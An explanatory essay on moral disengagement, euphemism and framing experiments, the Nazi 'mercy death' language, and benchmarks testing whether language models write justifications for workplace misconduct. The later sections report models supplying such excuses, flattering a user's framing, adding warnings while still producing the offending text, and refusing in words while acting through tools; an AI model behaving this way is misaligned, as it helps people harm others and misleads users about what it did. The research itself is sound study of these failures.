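# How language models justify harmful acts, and what this does to people's moral judgement

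## Moral disengagement, rationalisation and persuasion: the basic ideas

Moral disengagement is a psychological term for the ways people switch off self-blame for harm they do. They keep their moral standards but see the harmful act in a way that makes those standards no longer seem to apply. They may come to this view themselves or get it from a friend, a superior or a language model, which is an AI system trained on text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. When someone asks a chatbot about a family quarrel or a debt, its answer describes what a person did or plans to do, and that description can make a harmful act seem deserved, necessary or kind. Using mostly ideas that are older than language models, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test whether people who read such descriptions judge the act less harshly, feel less responsible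 for it, or go on to do it.

### One act in three descriptions

In a hypothetical case, an 81-year-old woman lives alone, is of sound mind and finds letters from the bank upsetting. Her son has driven her to medical appointments for six years. He has the password to her account because she once asked him to pay a bill. Without asking her, he moves her savings of £60,000 into an account in his own name. He uses it to pay her bills and to pay off some debts of his own.

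That description is fairly neutral. The same act can be made to sound justified by saying that the son, after six years of unpaid driving, has drawn on money he has more than earned. It can also be made to sound kind by saying that he has taken a burden off an anxious old woman, "to spare her the worry". Neither version contains a false statement of fact, but both leave out that she never agreed.

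Framing is the choice of words and emphasis used to describe the same facts. A framing effect is a change in judgement or choice caused by the description alone. Compassionate framing describes a harmful act as a kindness to the person harmed or to others. In ordinary talk, a change in framing usually brings new facts with it. Suppose the kind version added that the mother had begged her son to take over her money. A reader who then judged him more gently would be responding to new information, as readers should. A test of framing therefore has to change the wording without changing the facts.

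### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, observes that moral standards do not enforce themselves. People watch what they are doing, compare it with their standards and anticipate how they will feel about themselves afterwards. The prospect of self-condemnation holds them back. This check can fail in how the person sees the act, their own part in it, its effects, or the people it harms. Bandura describes eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, each of which belongs to one of these four points.

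Three mechanisms of moral disengagement change how a harmful act looks. *Moral justification* gives it a worthy purpose. *Euphemistic labelling* gives it a harmless name, as when soldiers call a bombing raid "servicing the target". *Advantageous comparison* sets it beside something worse. Two more mechanisms obscure who is responsible. *Displacement of responsibility* attributes the act to an authority, and *diffusion of responsibility* spreads it over a group or a series of small jobs that each seem innocent. *Disregard or distortion of consequences* hides the harm or plays it down. The remaining two concern the victim. *Dehumanisation* strips the victim of human qualities, and *attribution of blame* blames the victim or the circumstances for what happened.

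Bandura regards justification, euphemism and comparison as the most powerful set of mechanisms because they can replace guilt with self-approval. This makes compassionate framing particularly dangerous. A son who thinks he has earned the money feels entitled to it, whereas one who thinks he has spared his mother a worry can feel proud and may look for more to take over from her.

Moral disengagement is usually gradual. Bandura describes a prison guard who helped at 126 executions by gas. He strapped the prisoner's legs to the chair, so he could say that he was not the executioner. He earned $35 extra each time, which he called a lot of money for "baby-sitting". In the early days he would think about the execution once he got home, but eventually, he said, "it was just another job".

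### Sykes and Matza's five techniques

The sociologists Sykes and Matza had reached a similar idea four decades earlier, from the study of juvenile crime. Their paper *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957) doubted a leading theory of the time, that young offenders belong to a subculture whose values are the opposite of respectable ones. Many delinquents feel guilt or shame, admire honest people, and have rules about whom they must not rob. They would have little reason for any of this if they believed that theft was right.

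Their alternative was that offenders accept the rule and claim an exception. The law has exceptions of its own, such as self-defence, necessity and insanity. A neutralisation technique is a standard excuse that stretches this kind of defence further than a court or society at large would allow, so that a person can break a rule they still accept. Sykes and Matza listed five and gave each a slogan:

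- denial of responsibility ("I didn't mean it");
- denial of injury ("I didn't really hurt anybody");
- denial of the victim ("They had it coming to them");
- condemnation of the condemners ("Everybody's picking on me");
- appeal to higher loyalties ("I didn't do it for myself").

Sykes and Matza proposed that excuses come before a harmful act and make it possible, as well as softening blame afterwards. They offered this as a hypothesis and described the research of their day as scattered. It is the part of their theory that matters most for language models, because a person can ask a chatbot about a plan before acting on it.

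The two lists overlap a good deal, as the savings example shows.

| Mechanism of moral disengagement | What the son might tell himself | Nearest neutralisation technique |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | "Someone has to look after this family." | Appeal to higher loyalties |
| Euphemistic labelling | "I'm only tidying up her finances." | Denial of injury |
| Advantageous comparison | "A care home would have had the lot in two years." | No close match |
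| Displacement of responsibility | "The adviser told me to get it out of her name." | Denial of responsibility |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "My sister knew, and the bank let it through." | Denial of responsibility |
| Distortion of consequences | "She'll never notice the difference." | Denial of injury |
| Dehumanisation | "There's hardly anyone in there any more." | Denial of the victim, in part |
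| Attribution of blame | "If she opened her post, I wouldn't have had to." | Denial of the victim |

The table has no row for condemnation of the condemners. The son would be using it if his sister objected and he answered that she only visits at Christmas. Bandura's closest equivalent is a form of advantageous comparison in which people excuse a politician's lawbreaking by pointing to what the other side once did. The phrase "to spare her the worry" combines several entries, because it gives the act a good purpose and a mild name, and hides the loss.

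Ribeaud and Eisner (2010), in *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, asked whether the theories describe one thing under several names. They found that four questionnaires built on these theories correlated with one another, then built a single scale for excuses about aggression and tested it on a large sample of preadolescents. This is decent support for treating the lists as closely related. But a questionnaire of this kind measures how readily a person excuses harm in general, not whether an excuse played a part in a particular decision.

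### The "mercy death"

The best-documented historical case of compassionate framing is the Nazi programme to kill people with disabilities. In October 1939, Adolf Hitler signed a letter charging Philipp Bouhler, the head of his private chancellery, and Karl Brandt, his doctor, with widening the powers of certain physicians (Hitler, 1939, *Signed Letter by Hitler Authorizing Euthanasia Killings (Backdated to September 1, 1939)*). Patients who seemed incurable could, "upon a most careful diagnosis", "be accorded a mercy death". The order is one sentence long, and almost all of its phrases come from the language of good medicine. It also protected the killers from possible prosecution, according to *Backdated Order Authorizes "Euthanasia" Program* in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's Holocaust Encyclopedia.

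The practice did not match the wording. The Holocaust Encyclopedia's *Euthanasia Program and Aktion T4* describes how planners sent forms to hospitals, mental institutions and nursing homes. The forms emphasised each patient's capacity to work. Staff also used them to identify patients with certain psychiatric or neurological diagnoses, patients "not of German or 'related' blood", people held on criminal grounds and anyone who had been in the institution for more than five years. None of these categories concerned suffering or a wish to die. Teams of three doctors then decided from the paperwork whom to kill. By the programme's own count, staff gassed 70,273 people at six sites between January 1940 and August 1941. They sent the families urns of ash with an invented cause of death. Historians estimate that all phases of the programme killed about 250,000 people.

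The doctors and nurses who did the killing also used the language of mercy. Lifton, in *The Nazi Doctors*, quotes a physician from the children's programme who thought an order to shoot the children in their beds would not have worked. As it was, people felt that "this is not murder, it is a putting-to-sleep". In 1965 a Munich court acquitted 14 nurses from the hospital of Meseritz-Obrawalde, where at least 10,000 people are thought to have died. Wolland Blomberg, in *A Criminological Study of The Meseritz-Obrawalde Nurses During the Second Euthanasia Phase*, sorted the nurses' statements using an extended version of the neutralisation list. Denial of the patients' humanity was most common, followed by denial of responsibility. The nurses also spoke of "salvation" and "release". One of them, Anna G., recalled taking patients in her arms "lovingly" as she gave them the fatal dose, which she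 told them was a cure.

The main defendant, Luise Erdmann, knew that people were dying and disputed none of the facts, but she described them differently. *The Euthanasia Program & Nurses' Participation*, a student history (Cohen-Arazi, 2003), quotes her testimony: "I didn't see it as a murder but as a release".

The language's contribution to the killing is harder to establish. All these speakers had strong reasons to excuse themselves, as Lifton remarks of the physician, and the nurses spoke two decades after the events. Wolland Blomberg therefore treats the nurses' excuses as after-the-fact accounts, because the testimony cannot show whether a nurse already had a given excuse in mind at the time of the killing. Several nurses pleaded fear of punishment, which was a weak excuse even then, since one colleague, Elly Buchsenschuss, refused to kill and lost only her post as head nurse. The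 case does show that a state chose to describe mass murder in the language of compassion, and that people who carried out the murders later explained themselves in the same language.

### Telling a rationalisation from a justification

Every excuse on the two lists is sometimes true. People do act in self-defence, and some acts that break a rule hurt nobody. Sykes and Matza acknowledged this, but they were interested in how excuses deflect blame, whether or not they are valid. So finding that someone's reason matches an entry in the table doesn't show whether the reason is valid.

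A rationalisation is a justification produced to make a chosen act look acceptable, not to find out whether it is. A sound justification gives reasons that ought to persuade someone with no stake in the act, and it justifies only what those reasons support. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have made the person stop. If the son's reason is his mother's worry about money, he should drop the plan on learning that she is calm about it, prefer a remedy that leaves the savings in her name, and be willing to tell her what he has done. His own debts are the clearest sign that he is rationalising, because paying them does nothing to relieve her worry. The Nazi forms fail the same test because they did not ask who was suffering, which anyone running a programme of mercy would have needed to know.

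In a different case, the mother has advanced dementia, and a fraudster phones her every week and persuades her to transfer money. Years ago, while she was well, she signed a document giving her son authority over her finances. He moves her savings into a protected account in her name and sends his sister the statements. He too could say that he is sparing his mother the worry, and it would be true.

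These signs can be wrong. Someone with a bad motive can find a good argument, and a reason that a person thinks of afterwards may still be correct. We can learn something about a person from how they arrived at a reason, but rather little about the act.

Assisted dying shows why this matters. The law in some places, including the Netherlands and Canada, allows doctors to help certain patients die at their own request. Elsewhere the same act is a serious crime. Supporters argue that competent adults in unbearable suffering have the right to decide when to end it. Opponents argue that doctors should never kill, or that ill and disabled people will come under pressure to choose death to avoid being a burden. Some opponents cite the Nazi programme as a warning, although the Jewish Virtual Library's *Background & Overview of the Nazi Euthanasia (T-4) Program* says its killings bear little resemblance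 to contemporary concepts of euthanasia. The most obvious difference is that the Nazi programme killed patients without asking them.

Thoughtful people disagree about some acts that many regard as grave harms. A reader who opposes such an act can come to favour it after reading a careful argument, without their judgement being corrupted. The same is true of a reader who moves the other way. If people in a study judge an act more leniently after reading a text, this shows only that the text influenced them. Calling that influence damage requires further evidence, for instance that the facts were the same in every version, or that the text hid the fact that mattered.

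### Consequences, rules and omissions

Disputes like this often involve two ways of judging an act. Utilitarian judgement is based on the act's total consequences, and deontological judgement on whether it breaks a moral rule. A utilitarian would ask whether the transfer leaves the mother, the son and everyone else better or worse off overall. A deontologist would object that the son took what was not his without her consent, and might consider that enough to judge the act wrong. Philosophers defend both positions, and neither is a form of moral disengagement.

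But utilitarian reasoning is easy to abuse. Bandura describes how people make violence acceptable on utilitarian grounds. First they dismiss the peaceful options as useless. Then they judge that the harm they plan will prevent a greater harm. The second step depends on a forecast, and a person who already favours violence tends to overestimate the threat. The son can reason the same way. He decides that talking to his mother would only upset her, and that if he does nothing the money will go on scams or care-home fees.

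Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting. Many people would condemn the son for moving £5,000 to himself but judge him less harshly if he merely failed to cancel an old standing order that had paid him £5,000 by mistake, even though his mother loses the same amount. Calling this a bias implies that the distinction is mistaken, but many doctors and lawyers see a real moral difference between withdrawing treatment and giving a lethal drug, and a deontologist can defend it. It is clearly a problem when the same person's verdict flips because someone has reworded an action as an inaction.

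### Whether reasons change moral judgements

None of this explains how a description affects a person's judgement. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral judgement usually starts with an intuition, a quick sense of approval or disapproval that people have without knowing how they reached it. Reasoning is slow and deliberate, and it mostly comes later, when somebody asks for an explanation. Haidt compared a person at that point to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. His example is a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most people immediately say that it was wrong. They offer reasons that the story has already ruled out, and they still say it was wrong when they have no reasons left.

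Haidt left room for reasoning. People can argue themselves out of an intuition, or imagine another person's position and feel differently, though he thought both were rare. In his account, other people change our moral judgements far more often. Their arguments persuade by triggering new feelings in us, and simply knowing that a friend holds a view also influences us. If he is right, compassionate framing would work by producing tenderness where the bare facts would have produced indignation. Haidt presented his model as a plausible alternative to older theories, not as established fact, because much of the evidence came from research on other kinds of judgement.

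The main objection, made by Pizarro and Bloom (2003) in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, is that earlier thinking shapes which moral feelings arise. They accept that these feelings are fast and that people often cannot explain them. But anger at a student who missed an exam turns into sympathy at the news of a death in the family, and both feelings, though quick, depend on what one believes has happened. People also shape their later reactions by choosing what to look at and what to avoid. Many real questions, such as how much to give to charity or what one owes to one's friends, produce no gut response, so people have to think about them. Even if such thinking is uncommon, Pizarro and Bloom argue, how often something happens is a poor guide to how much it matters.

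*Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010) defends the intuitionist model against a proposal to treat reasoning and intuition as equal partners, on the ground that everyday reasoning is too weak to play an equal role.

Framing can change judgements on either account. On Haidt's, it triggers a new feeling. On Pizarro and Bloom's, it changes how the reader understands the situation, which then changes the feeling. The accounts differ on what might protect a reader. Pizarro and Bloom's gives more hope that supplying the missing facts and allowing time to think will undo the effect. Haidt's suggests that an argument alone will do little, and that a second description that makes the mother's loss vivid would do more.

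### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence meant to change what a person believes or does, including a good argument. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's reasoning. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false.

Suppose the son wants his sister's support. If he shows her bank records of payments to a fraudster, he is persuading her with evidence. If he rings at midnight and tells her that a daughter who cared would agree right now, he is manipulating her, though he may not have lied. If he tells her that their mother consented, he is deceiving her. She may then reason well and still reach the wrong answer, because he has given her a false premise.

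Manipulation and deception often occur together, and manipulation is hard to distinguish from an honest emotional appeal. The definitions are also hard to apply to language models, because they depend on what an influence is "meant" to do, and it is disputed whether models have intentions. Researchers can instead study the tactics in the text, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt, and the effects on readers.

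### From a model's words to a person's conduct

For a language model to cause harm by justifying a harmful act, four things have to happen in order: the model writes the justification, a person reads it, the person's judgement of the act changes, and then their conduct changes. Evidence for one step does not show that the next one follows.

The first link is the model's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative tactics or, more broadly, describes harmful acts in flattering terms. One likely source is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or approve of them more than the facts warrant. If a son describes the transfer as a kindness, the model may repeat his description in better prose. The second link depends on how people use chatbots. Text that a researcher extracts with an elaborate prompt may never reach an ordinary user.

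The last two links concern efficacy, which is how often people's beliefs or acts change afterwards. Studies commonly report the size of a change as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If readers of a neutral account rate the son's act at 6 out of 7 for wrongness, readers of the compassionate account rate it at 5.5, and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

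A change in how people rate an act doesn't show that they will behave differently. People often judge strangers in a story more freely than they act themselves, and a mild change of opinion may fade by the next day. Someone who has already decided to take money may also ask a chatbot for reasons to do it, in which case the records will contain both the justification and the act even if the justification had no effect. To test whether a justification changes behaviour, a study has to compare what people do after reading it with what similar people do without reading it.

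## Psychology experiments on wording and moral judgement without AI

Long before chatbots, psychologists tested how rewording descriptions of harmful acts affected people's judgement of them. They usually assign each reader one of two or more wordings at random, so that the groups differ only by chance and in what they read. In most of these experiments, readers then give a rating on a scale. In a few, people do harm or believe that they are doing it.

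### Insulting the victim

*Disinhibition of Aggression through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims* (Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, 1975) reports the best-known experiment on conduct. Seventy-two male students acted as "supervisors" in teams of three. Whenever a group in another room made a poor decision, the supervisors had to punish it with an electric shock, choosing a strength from 1 to 10. Nobody actually received a shock. Before they started, the supervisors overheard an assistant telling the experimenter about the other group. Some heard that its members were perceptive and understanding, others heard that they were an "animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard neither praise nor criticism.

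Supervisors who had overheard the insult gave stronger shocks. The insult made more difference than the experiment's other manipulation, whether a supervisor felt personally responsible for the shock or shared responsibility with the team. The gap was widest when the shocks were failing to improve the group's decisions, because supervisors then increased the shocks for the "rotten" group, while the praised group got mild shocks throughout. Supervisors who had heard the insult were also more willing to offer excuses for punishing, and those who offered excuses punished harder. This last finding is a correlation, so it doesn't show whether the excuses came first.

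The result is valuable because it is about what people did, but it isn't a clean test of framing. "Rotten" is an accusation, and the assistant who made it had apparently met the group. A supervisor who believed it therefore had new, false information about the people in the next room. The sample was also small, with at most a dozen men for each combination of label and responsibility.

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, Webber (2014) argued that weaknesses in earlier research left it unclear whether dehumanisation causes harmful behaviour. Webber's experiments measured the killing of insects, which researchers can make seem more or less human without insulting anyone. This design tests what people do rather than what they say, but killing an insect is very different from harming a person.

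The effect of dehumanisation seems to depend on why someone is doing the harm. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) separated harm done for gain from harm done because the victim seems to deserve it. Participants read vignettes (short written scenarios) and said what they would do. Dehumanising language made them more willing to hurt a stranger for money, but not more willing to hurt a stranger who had behaved immorally. One plausible reason is that punishment needs a victim who can understand and deserve it, and dehumanising language denies the victim those capacities. Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2024, in a project that re-ran online experiments.

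If that distinction holds, dehumanising words would be most useful to someone like the son in the savings example, who stands to gain. But he is more likely to use compassionate framing, which treats his mother as fully human and presents the act as looking after her. Experiments on insults don't measure how well that works. Experiments on euphemism come closer, because they rename the act without changing how the victim is described.

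### Renaming the act

Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling the narrative*, showed 1,906 US residents short statements that described a person's action using either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, gives the example of Emily, who works at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse". In the first two of the four studies in *Controlling the narrative*, participants rated how much they agreed with the action and how true and how deceptive the statement was. They also judged whether it was strictly speaking a lie. In the third study, they judged the person who made the statement.

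People approved of the actions more when they read the agreeable term. Yet they considered both kinds of description largely honest, and they thought speakers who used them were considerably more moral and trustworthy than liars. This second finding is more worrying, because a speaker who says "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture" gets much of the benefit of lying but loses little of the trust that a liar would lose if found out.

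The fourth study tested a possible remedy by giving some participants factual details about the event as well as the loaded description. Walker (2023) reports in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* that these details reduced the effect of the wording but did not eliminate it. Part of a euphemism's effect therefore comes from missing information. Someone who doesn't know what happened has to guess from the word, and a mild word suggests a mild act. Guessing this way is fairly sensible, but being swayed by the wording after learning the details is harder to defend.

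Walker's thesis reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants and extends the work to American politics. Partisans rated a speaker who described events in their own side's slanted vocabulary as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than one who described the same events neutrally. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the events themselves when each group read descriptions in its own side's terms.

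All these ratings concerned fictional people, and in the original four studies participants knew nothing about the speaker's motives. Readers who distrust a speaker might discount the pleasant words. Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool*, tested this with companies, which many people distrust. They recruited 680 people through a French online work platform. Half read six scenarios in which a company behaved badly, described in plain or euphemistic terms, and the other half read six in which it behaved well. Participants rated each act from 1 (very unethical) to 7 (very ethical) and said whether they would sign a petition about it. The results for the bad acts were as follows, with 170 people reading each version.

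| Plain wording | Euphemism | Average rating, plain → euphemism | Would sign a petition against it, plain → euphemism |
|---|---|---|---|
| "polluted the river" | "discharged effluents in the river" | 1.18 → 1.08 | 84% → 84% |
| "paid a € 200,000 bribe" | "paid a € 200,000 soft commission" | 1.56 → 2.00 | 53% → 50% |
| a supplier that "employs young children" | one that "hires young employees under the legal working age" | 1.18 → 1.76 | 80% → 65% |
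| "spread sewage sludge" | "spread biosolids" | 2.35 → 3.18 | 48% → 35% |
| "fired several employees" | "invited several collaborators to continue their career in more promising sectors" | 3.52 → 4.71 | 11% → 6% |
| used "strategic moral harassment" to make staff resign | had to "highly increase several professional constraints", leading to resignations | 1.11 → 3.00 | 81% → 28% |

Euphemism softened the ratings in five of the six cases and made them very slightly harsher in the river case. People who thought companies hypocritical were swayed by euphemisms for bad acts about as much as everyone else.

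The size of the effects is harder to interpret, because some of the pairs differ in more than wording. Farrow and colleagues tried to use pairs with much the same meaning, but accepted that a euphemism and its plain equivalent often overlap only in part. The biggest change by far is in the harassment case, where the euphemistic version leaves out that the company was trying to force people out to avoid paying compensation, so readers who forgave the company more easily had also been told less. "Young employees under the legal working age" could describe fifteen-year-olds, unlike "young children", and some readers presumably didn't know what biosolids were. The bribery pair is the fairest test, because both versions state the amount, who received it and what the company wanted in return, and only the name of the payment differs. The rating rose by less than half a point out of seven, and the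 share of readers willing to sign a petition barely changed.

So renaming an act without changing anything else softens judgement, but only modestly in this case. The large effects in the table come from euphemisms that also hide something.

*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) further supports the modest effect with a series of experiments on bribery and fraud, involving 3,081 participants in total. Euphemistic labels made the offences seem less serious, so participants wanted less punishment for the offenders. Openly prompting participants to translate the euphemism back into the plain term shrank the effect but did not remove it, so people who knew what the word stood for still did not adjust their judgement far enough.

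Some euphemisms seem to have no effect. *Pork Or Pig Beef Or Cow* reports two randomised trials by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, comparing "pork" and "beef" with "pig" and "cow". The wording made no significant difference to people's agreement with statements in favour of animal welfare, or to how much meat they reported eating. The second result is unsurprising, since the wording of a questionnaire can't change what people have already eaten. The first fits the pattern of the other studies, because everyone already knows where pork comes from, so the word doesn't conceal it.

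None of these experiments observed behaviour. The petition question came closest, but it measured only willingness to sign. Farrow and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Rittenburg, Gladney and Stephenson (2016) on business decisions, in which participants were more likely to say they would take a questionable action themselves when it had a euphemistic name. This is closer to the situation of someone planning a harmful act, but the study still measured only stated intentions.

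### "Kill" and "save"

Like the bribery pair, life-and-death dilemmas let researchers change the wording while keeping the facts nearly constant. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will hit one person. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half their participants dilemmas of this kind in a "kill" wording and the other half the same dilemmas in a "save" wording. The "kill" wording describes diverting the trolley as killing the person on the side track, and the "save" wording describes it as saving the five on the main track. Readers of either version could see that five people would live and one would die if the trolley was diverted.

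Participants were more favourable to diverting the trolley when the text used the word "save". Missing information can't explain this difference, though it might explain the one with biosolids. Both wordings are true, but "kill" draws attention to the rule that the bystander would break, and "save" to the good that would come of diverting the trolley. A single verb can therefore move a reader towards deontological or utilitarian judgement without giving an argument for either. Compassionate framing shifts attention in a similar way, as when the son speaks of sparing his mother worry and so draws attention to the good his act would do.

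However, *It's not right but it's permitted*, a later study of wording in moral dilemmas, describes the effect of emotional phrasing as significant but subtle, citing Petrinovich and O'Neill. The study itself is about the wording of the question put to participants. Asking whether an act is "right" is different from asking whether it is "permitted", which makes it harder to compare results across experiments. All this work measures judgements about hypothetical trolley dilemmas, and provides little evidence of how people would act in a real one.

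### Defending an answer one never gave

In the studies described so far, someone other than the participant chose the words. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) examined how people respond to a moral position they believe is their own. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard, with twelve moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles. The others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale as a means of fighting crime and terrorism.

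The researchers used a trick clipboard. Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded the page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to the board, exposing the opposite statements underneath but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had strongly agreed that mass surveillance ought to be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it ought to be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

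The researchers left out neutral answers, which mean the same when the statement is reversed, and trials in which the trick failed. Participants corrected 47% of the remaining 271 reversals, nearly always assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know anyone's original answers judged transcripts of the explanations. Counting only unanimous judgements, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their stated view at least once.

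Some of the people who missed reversals had clear opinions. The undetected reversals moved a person's position by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with more extreme answers noticed reversals more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing than the rest. Politically active people were somewhat better, but only on the current issues.

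Some participants may have noticed the trick but been too embarrassed to say so. After each statement the interviewer summed up the participant's supposed view ("so you do agree that...?"), and it is awkward to contradict a stranger who is reading from your own form. Hall and colleagues anticipated this and told participants that they had no agenda and no time limit. Afterwards they asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and invited people to say if they had suspected it. Few said they had. Embarrassment may explain some of the silence, but it doesn't readily explain participants' fluent arguments for the views attributed to them.

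The results only partly support Haidt's theory. As it predicts, people can give reasons for a position they did not reason their way into. But if moral judgement rests on quick gut feelings, the reversed statement should have felt wrong, and often it apparently didn't. Hall and colleagues conclude that argument, even after the fact, may shape moral views more than intuitionist theories allow.

Whether the new position lasts matters for any claim about harm, but Hall and colleagues' survey can't show this because they told everyone about the trick at the end. Their research group, the Choice Blindness Lab at Lund University, reports later work in which people's preferences shifted to match what they believed they had chosen earlier. It also reports a further survey in 2013 that reversed people's attitudes by the same method. These follow-ups are by the technique's inventors, so they carry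 less weight than independent replications would. The original experiment recorded people's ratings and what they were prepared to say in defence of a view, which is about as close as a park survey can get to observing rationalisation. It did not measure harmful conduct.

### Reasons that arrive after a decision

Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, found that reading arguments from others rarely changes people's decisions about a moral dilemma. Participants first chose between two options. They then read reasons for their chosen option, for the other one, or for both, and decided again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their minds more often than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most participants kept to their first decision whichever reasons they read, and that decision predicted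 the final one far better than the reasons did. Participants also rated the reasons for their own side more highly.

An Iranian study of the same question, *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions* (Ahmadi, 2019), reached the conclusion in its title. It recruited participants by sending invitations to 75,000 e-mail addresses.

People can have good reason to stick to a decision. The standard dilemmas have strong arguments on both sides, and someone who has thought for a minute about killing one person to save five has probably already thought of the main ones, so hearing them again is no reason to switch. Still, people's preference for reasons that support their own side suggests that they are not just calmly reconsidering. The cases were also hypothetical, so changing one's mind had no practical consequences.

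The finding that a page of reasons does not shift people's verdicts seems to conflict with the work on euphemism, where changing one word does. Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure the effects. A wording effect is a difference between the averages of two groups, and the averages can differ by half a point on a seven-point scale while nearly everyone still condemns the bribe. Stanley and colleagues counted people who switched from one option to the other, which is a much stricter test.

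Timing probably explains more. People reading a euphemism haven't judged the act yet, so the word helps shape their judgement, whereas people reading opposing reasons have already taken a position and treat the reasons as a challenge to it. The clipboard trick fits this explanation because people defended whatever position they thought they already held, even one the trick had falsely attributed to them. The bribery and fraud experiments fit too, because restoring the plain word afterwards only partly corrected the first impression. Readers also recognise that an argument is meant to persuade them, but they take a description as information, and Walker's participants accepted the loaded descriptions as honest.

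This explanation is a conjecture, because it combines separate experiments that used different materials. A direct test would use one harmful act and give people either a slanted description or an explicit argument, either before or after their first judgement. If timing is what matters, the argument should work much better before the first judgement than after it. In the savings example, the son's claim "I've spared her the worry" would then work best if his sister heard it before she saw the bank statement.

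## Tests of whether language models write justifications for harmful acts

In the experiments on wording, people wrote the slanted descriptions. Researchers use benchmarks to test whether language models will write them on request. A benchmark is a fixed set of requests that researchers send to several models to compare their answers. They count how often each model refuses, and some also examine what the other answers contain. Another language model usually scores the answers because there can be thousands of them. These tests measure how readily a model writes such descriptions, but not how the descriptions affect readers, because nobody who might act on them reads them.

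### Excuses for misconduct at work

The most direct test is MoralRatBench, which Miller, Meservy and Hart describe in *Beyond Overt Harm* (2026). It covers requests for help justifying an ethically questionable decision at work. The requests draw on Sykes and Matza's theory, which lists five excuses. Criminologists have since added others, and *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) mentions two of them, the defence of necessity and postponement, in which the offender puts off moral concern.

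MoralRatBench has 12 neutralisation techniques. Miller and colleagues combined each of them with 20 workplace scenarios, and asked for the justification in 5 output formats:

12 × 20 × 5 = 1,200 cases for each model

In a made-up example, a manager has hidden a safety fault from a customer and asks a chatbot for an e-mail explaining that silence protected the team's jobs. This is an appeal to higher loyalties. In another case, the fault would be the same but the e-mail would argue that no customer was hurt, which is denial of injury. Each technique appears in 100 cases with the same 20 scenarios, so if models resist one excuse less than another, milder misconduct can't be the reason.

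Each case has two turns, so the test continues after the model's first answer. Miller and colleagues tested eight leading models and found that resistance varied substantially, and that a model that refused at first did not always keep refusing. A single-turn test would count such a model as safe, although a real user who wants an excuse can ask again.

Models had more trouble resisting some techniques than others, particularly those that use moral language, such as the son's "to spare her the worry." A plausible explanation is that a model can question a factual claim like "nobody was hurt" more easily than an appeal to a widely shared value, like "I did it for my team." A request for a moral justification also looks much like a request for honest ethical advice. If Bandura was right about the power of moral justification, models are worst at resisting the techniques that matter most.

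*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that covers a wider range of help with professional misconduct. It contains 3,433 requests, generated by a language model, that each conflict with a clause in one of fifteen Russian professional codes, including those for notaries, nurses and auditors. Many of the requested texts look harmless, such as a procurement officer's justification for choosing a supplier. The researchers tested fourteen combinations of model and reasoning setting, which controls whether a model works through a problem before answering. In eleven of them, the model wrote text that broke the code in response to most of the requests.

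Most of these answers came without a warning. When a model did add one, it still supplied the offending text nearly three-quarters of the time, which Anichkov and colleagues call "safety theatre". They count such an answer as a violation. That seems right for a justification, since a user can delete the warning and send the rest.

Some recent models do better on other tests. Philosophy Bench, by Benedict Brady, has 100 everyday scenarios, such as one in which a doctor wants to bypass the protocol to enrol a minor in a cancer study. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle. That figure isn't directly comparable with the TenetBench results because the requests differ.

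A model may also refuse a request in words but still carry it out, since many models can now use software tools, for example to send a message or change a file. *Lumen-bench* (2026) therefore scores responses to unethical workplace requests by the tools the model uses and ignores what it writes. Each request also comes in five versions with an added sentence of social pressure. The text matters more in tests of justifications, because it is what the user wanted.

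### Moral reasons to suit the user

Early work on which reasons models give when justifying something drew on moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop. The theory explains moral disagreement by the different weight people give to values such as care, loyalty and authority. In *Moral Mimicry*, Simmons (2022) gave models from the GPT-3 and OPT families a liberal or conservative identity. The moral reasons the models wrote reflected the biases associated with the assigned group in the United States.

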